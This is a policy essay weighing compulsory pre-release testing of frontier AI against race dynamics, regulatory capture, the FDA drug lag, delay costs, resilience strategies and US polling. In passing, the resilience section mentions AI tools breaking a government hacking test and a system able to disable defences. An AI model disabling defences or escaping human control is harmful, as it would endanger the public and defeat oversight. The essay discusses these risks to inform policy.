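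How much of its lead a country loses also depends on whether training has to stop during testing. Suppose a country is nine months ahead, and every new model needs three months of testing before release. If its companies train the next model while testing the last one, every release comes three months late and the country stays six months ahead. If training has to stop each time, the delays add up, and the lead is gone after three models. The race objection is therefore much stronger against pauses in training than against tests before release.

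Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2016) model a race of this kind in *Racing to the Precipice*. Each team has a level of skill and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score for skill minus safety wins, and the chance of disaster is 1 minus the winner's safety level. If the teams know each other's skill and think losing is as bad as a disaster, the leader can afford only as much safety as its lead:

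safety = leader's skill − second team's skill

A lead of 0.3 therefore leaves a 70 per cent chance of disaster, and a lead of 0.1 leaves a 90 per cent chance. In this model, safety measures do slow a country down, as Sacks says, but the disaster comes from the winner's own system, so winning the race does not protect anyone from it. A country that is ahead can use some of its lead for testing, and an agreement would let it test more.

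The problem is easier to solve among companies in the same country. A company that tests voluntarily may lose customers to one that doesn't, but a law requiring both to test removes that disadvantage. This is a reason to make testing compulsory, although doing so doesn't help against foreign rivals.

### Do tests protect the largest companies?

Sacks also accuses Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, of *regulatory capture*, meaning that he wants to use fear of AI to obtain rules that only Anthropic can easily follow. In June 2026, Amodei had called for outside testing and a government power to block dangerous models. Miller, in *Anthropic Armageddon*, argues that the next breakthroughs are more likely to come from small, unencumbered developers, and that Amodei's proposals would protect Anthropic, once a small company itself, from competition. A House of Lords committee had already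 warned in 2024 of a "real and growing" risk of regulatory capture, according to the technology-law group SCL.

A test that costs $5 million takes 10 per cent of the annual revenue of a company that earns $50 million a year. Kahn puts Anthropic's annual revenue at about $65 billion, so the same test would take less than 0.01 per cent of its revenue.

Amodei replied that Anthropic tries to slow down frontier companies while giving smaller competitors an advantage. The June proposal's thresholds support him, because they exempt developers whose AI revenue and research spending are both below the limits. In 2025, Anthropic's *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* suggested a revenue limit of around $100 million, so the newer limit of $500 million would exempt more companies. The fines would rise with a company's worldwide revenue, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments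 to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*.

Existing laws are less consistent. California's law has a similar revenue limit, but the EU's rules on models with systemic risk have none. Few small companies can afford to train a model large enough to fall under the EU rules, but more will cross that threshold as training gets cheaper.

Exempting small companies can leave dangerous models uncovered, because a small company can build one. A developer that gives its models away may have little revenue, so California's revenue limit could excuse it from publishing a plan. Anthropic's alternative test, based on research spending, might cover it. Governments could instead apply the rules to small developers and pay for their tests. Similarly, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) waives the fee for a small company's first drug application.

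Thresholds also leave two problems unsolved. Strict tests could discourage large developers from publishing downloadable models, which would hurt the start-ups that build on them. Large companies can still influence the rules. The Institute for Security and Technology found that OpenAI's proposal for federal rules was far more detailed about overriding state laws than about the measurements and assessors needed to make the rules work. Overriding state laws would help OpenAI immediately, whether or not the tests worked.

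The economist Bruce Yandle pointed out in 1983 that American Baptists and bootleggers both favoured banning Sunday alcohol sales, the Baptists for moral reasons and the bootleggers for profit. A rule can benefit Anthropic and still be worth having, whether or not Amodei is sincere, so critics need to show that its harm to competition outweighs its benefit to safety.

### The drug lag

Before 1962, a new medicine could go on sale in the United States after 60 days unless the FDA objected. After the sedative thalidomide caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, mostly in Europe, Congress required companies to prove that a drug worked and wait for approval before selling it. The old law had been enough to stop thalidomide itself, which the FDA had refused to approve.

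In *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973), the economist Sam Peltzman studied the results of the law. The number of new drugs fell from about 41 a year before it to about 16 afterwards, and Peltzman blamed the law for most of the fall. He found little sign that the remaining drugs were better. He compared the overall effect on patients to a 5 to 10 per cent tax on everything they spent on medicines.

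Later research supports part of this. Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas (1978) compared the United States with Britain, which did not require proof of effectiveness for most of the 1960s. The number of new drugs per dollar of research fell in both countries, but it fell much more in the United States, so the law was probably one cause among several.

Critics called the wait for drugs already on sale abroad a "drug lag". The pharmacologist William Wardell estimated that practolol, a heart drug available in Britain, could save about 10,000 American lives a year. Practolol later proved to damage some patients' eyes and abdominal linings, and its maker withdrew it from general use in the mid-1970s. A full count would include the heart patients who died without the drug and the people it would have injured.

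Much of the delay came from a shortage of staff. In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge companies fees to hire more reviewers, in return for faster decisions. *Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA* (Philipson and colleagues, 2008) estimated that the faster access saved between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life, while drugs that later proved unsafe led to the loss of at most 56,000. However, *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) found that drugs approved just before a review deadline were more likely to have safety problems later.

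For AI, this is a strong argument for hiring enough examiners before making approval compulsory. It is a weaker argument against testing, because a drug mainly harms the people who take it, while a dangerous AI system could harm people who never used it.

### A year's delay against a disaster

Suppose AI would save 500,000 lives a year through better medicines and diagnosis, and a control delays all of this by a year. If the aim is to save as many lives as possible, the delay is worthwhile when it reduces the chance of disaster by more than

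lives lost to the delay ÷ deaths in the disaster

Someone more hopeful might expect AI to halve the world's death rate. About 60 million people die each year, so a year's delay would then result in about 30 million more deaths. The table shows the smallest reduction in risk, in percentage points, that would justify each delay.

| Deaths in the disaster | Delay costs 500,000 lives | Delay costs 30 million lives |
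|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 5 | Never worthwhile |
| 100 million | 0.5 | 30 |
| 8 billion | 0.006 | 0.4 |

If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that AI will kill everyone, a control that would prevent a quarter of such disasters reduces the risk by 0.025 percentage points. That reduction justifies the delay in the first column but not in the second. People who agree about the danger can therefore disagree about controls because they expect different benefits.

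Most proposed controls would cause much less delay than a year without AI. During a three-month test, people can keep using older models. If those provide 80 per cent of the benefit, the loss is a twentieth of that from a year without any AI (0.25 × 0.2 = 0.05). The hopeful estimate falls from 30 million lives to 1.5 million, and cutting the risk by about 0.02 percentage points is enough to justify the test. The same control is then worthwhile in both columns of the table. A ten-year ban would cause ten times the loss of the delays in the table and would be harder to justify.

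Wallsten, Oh Lam and Lovin (2025), in *Comments filed with the Office of Science and Technology Policy*, object that nobody has reliable estimates of either the probability or the cost of such disasters. They want governments to measure harms before imposing rules, and to ask whether an AI system does worse than whatever people would use without it. That comparison is right for a medical AI system that sometimes makes mistakes. But the lack of a reliable estimate of extinction risk is no reason to assume that the risk is negligible.

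Weak controls can also cause delays. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee cites estimates that AI could add up to £38 billion a year to British output, but it thinks people will not adopt AI widely unless they trust it. The committee says recent incidents have already damaged that trust.

### Building resilience instead

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that governments should put most of their effort into making society better able to withstand harm from AI, rather than into limiting who can build or hold powerful models. Their suggestions include reporting incidents, protecting whistleblowers, strengthening computer security and helping defenders use AI.

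Part of their case is that a model often cannot distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. A marketing email and a fraudulent one can use the same words to ask a customer to click a link. Email filters and web browsers have more information about the sender and the link, so they are better placed to stop the fraud.

They also think limits on access are fragile. As the cost of building a given model falls, more people can build it, and one leak can defeat the whole policy. Better defences work against an attacker using any model, including a Chinese model that Parliament could not control, so resilience is a good answer to foreign rivals.

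But resilience takes time. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to change society over decades because organizations are slow to adapt, but attackers may adapt faster than hospitals. Constantin reports that two OpenAI tools broke AISI's hardest hacking test in five hours. Software companies can repair some weaknesses within days, while a country may need years to build vaccine factories. Resilience also offers little protection against a system that could disable the defences.

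Controls before deployment can provide some of the time needed to build resilience. Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos, for example, let selected partners find and repair weaknesses before attackers had anything similar. The Decoder reports that Anthropic's June proposal also combines testing with spending on defences against biological and cyber attacks. Spending on resilience is most clearly an alternative to controls when the harm is limited and people can recover from it.

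### What American voters say

American voters favour controls by large margins, although polls do not show how much delay they would accept. In the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), 71 per cent supported compulsory safety testing before release and 13 per cent opposed it. Support was 72 per cent among both Democrats and Republicans. The institute surveyed 1,007 likely voters on 10 and 11 June through opt-in online panels.

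That question was about a single proposal. When voters were asked to choose between required and voluntary government review, 65 per cent preferred required review and 22 per cent preferred voluntary review. Among voters under 35, only 50 per cent preferred required review.

Support for a temporary ban on systems more powerful than today's depended heavily on the alternative. The ban beat no regulation by 63 per cent to 17, but lost to compulsory safety standards by 66 to 21. The standards option mentioned preventing bioweapons and keeping AI under human control, while the no-regulation option made users solely responsible for illegal activity. Many voters who chose the ban over no regulation were probably rejecting the no-regulation option.

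Supporters of a ban often cite a 64 per cent figure from the Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025). The figure combines people who thought nobody should develop superhuman AI until it was proven safe and controllable with people who thought nobody should ever develop it. The question was about development, so the figure does not measure support for tests before deployment. The institute campaigns for a ban, and it gave the 2,000 adults it surveyed descriptions of the technology and asked them about its benefits and risks.

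Researchers at RAND, a policy research organization, asked a milder question in March and April 2025. Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle (2026), in *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed*, report that 78 per cent of 2,000 adults rated the importance of monitoring and overseeing the most capable systems at 6 or higher out of 10, and almost half rated it 10. The question did not mention testing before release, so someone who wanted a regulator to act only after an accident could also have given a high score.

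In the RAND survey, about 72 per cent of respondents rated the importance of American leadership in AI at least 6 out of 10, and the same share rated their concern about Chinese leadership that highly. But when asked whom they would trust most to manage and operate advanced AI, respondents most often answered "none of the above". Of those who chose one of the options, more than half picked a multinational or public-private partnership.
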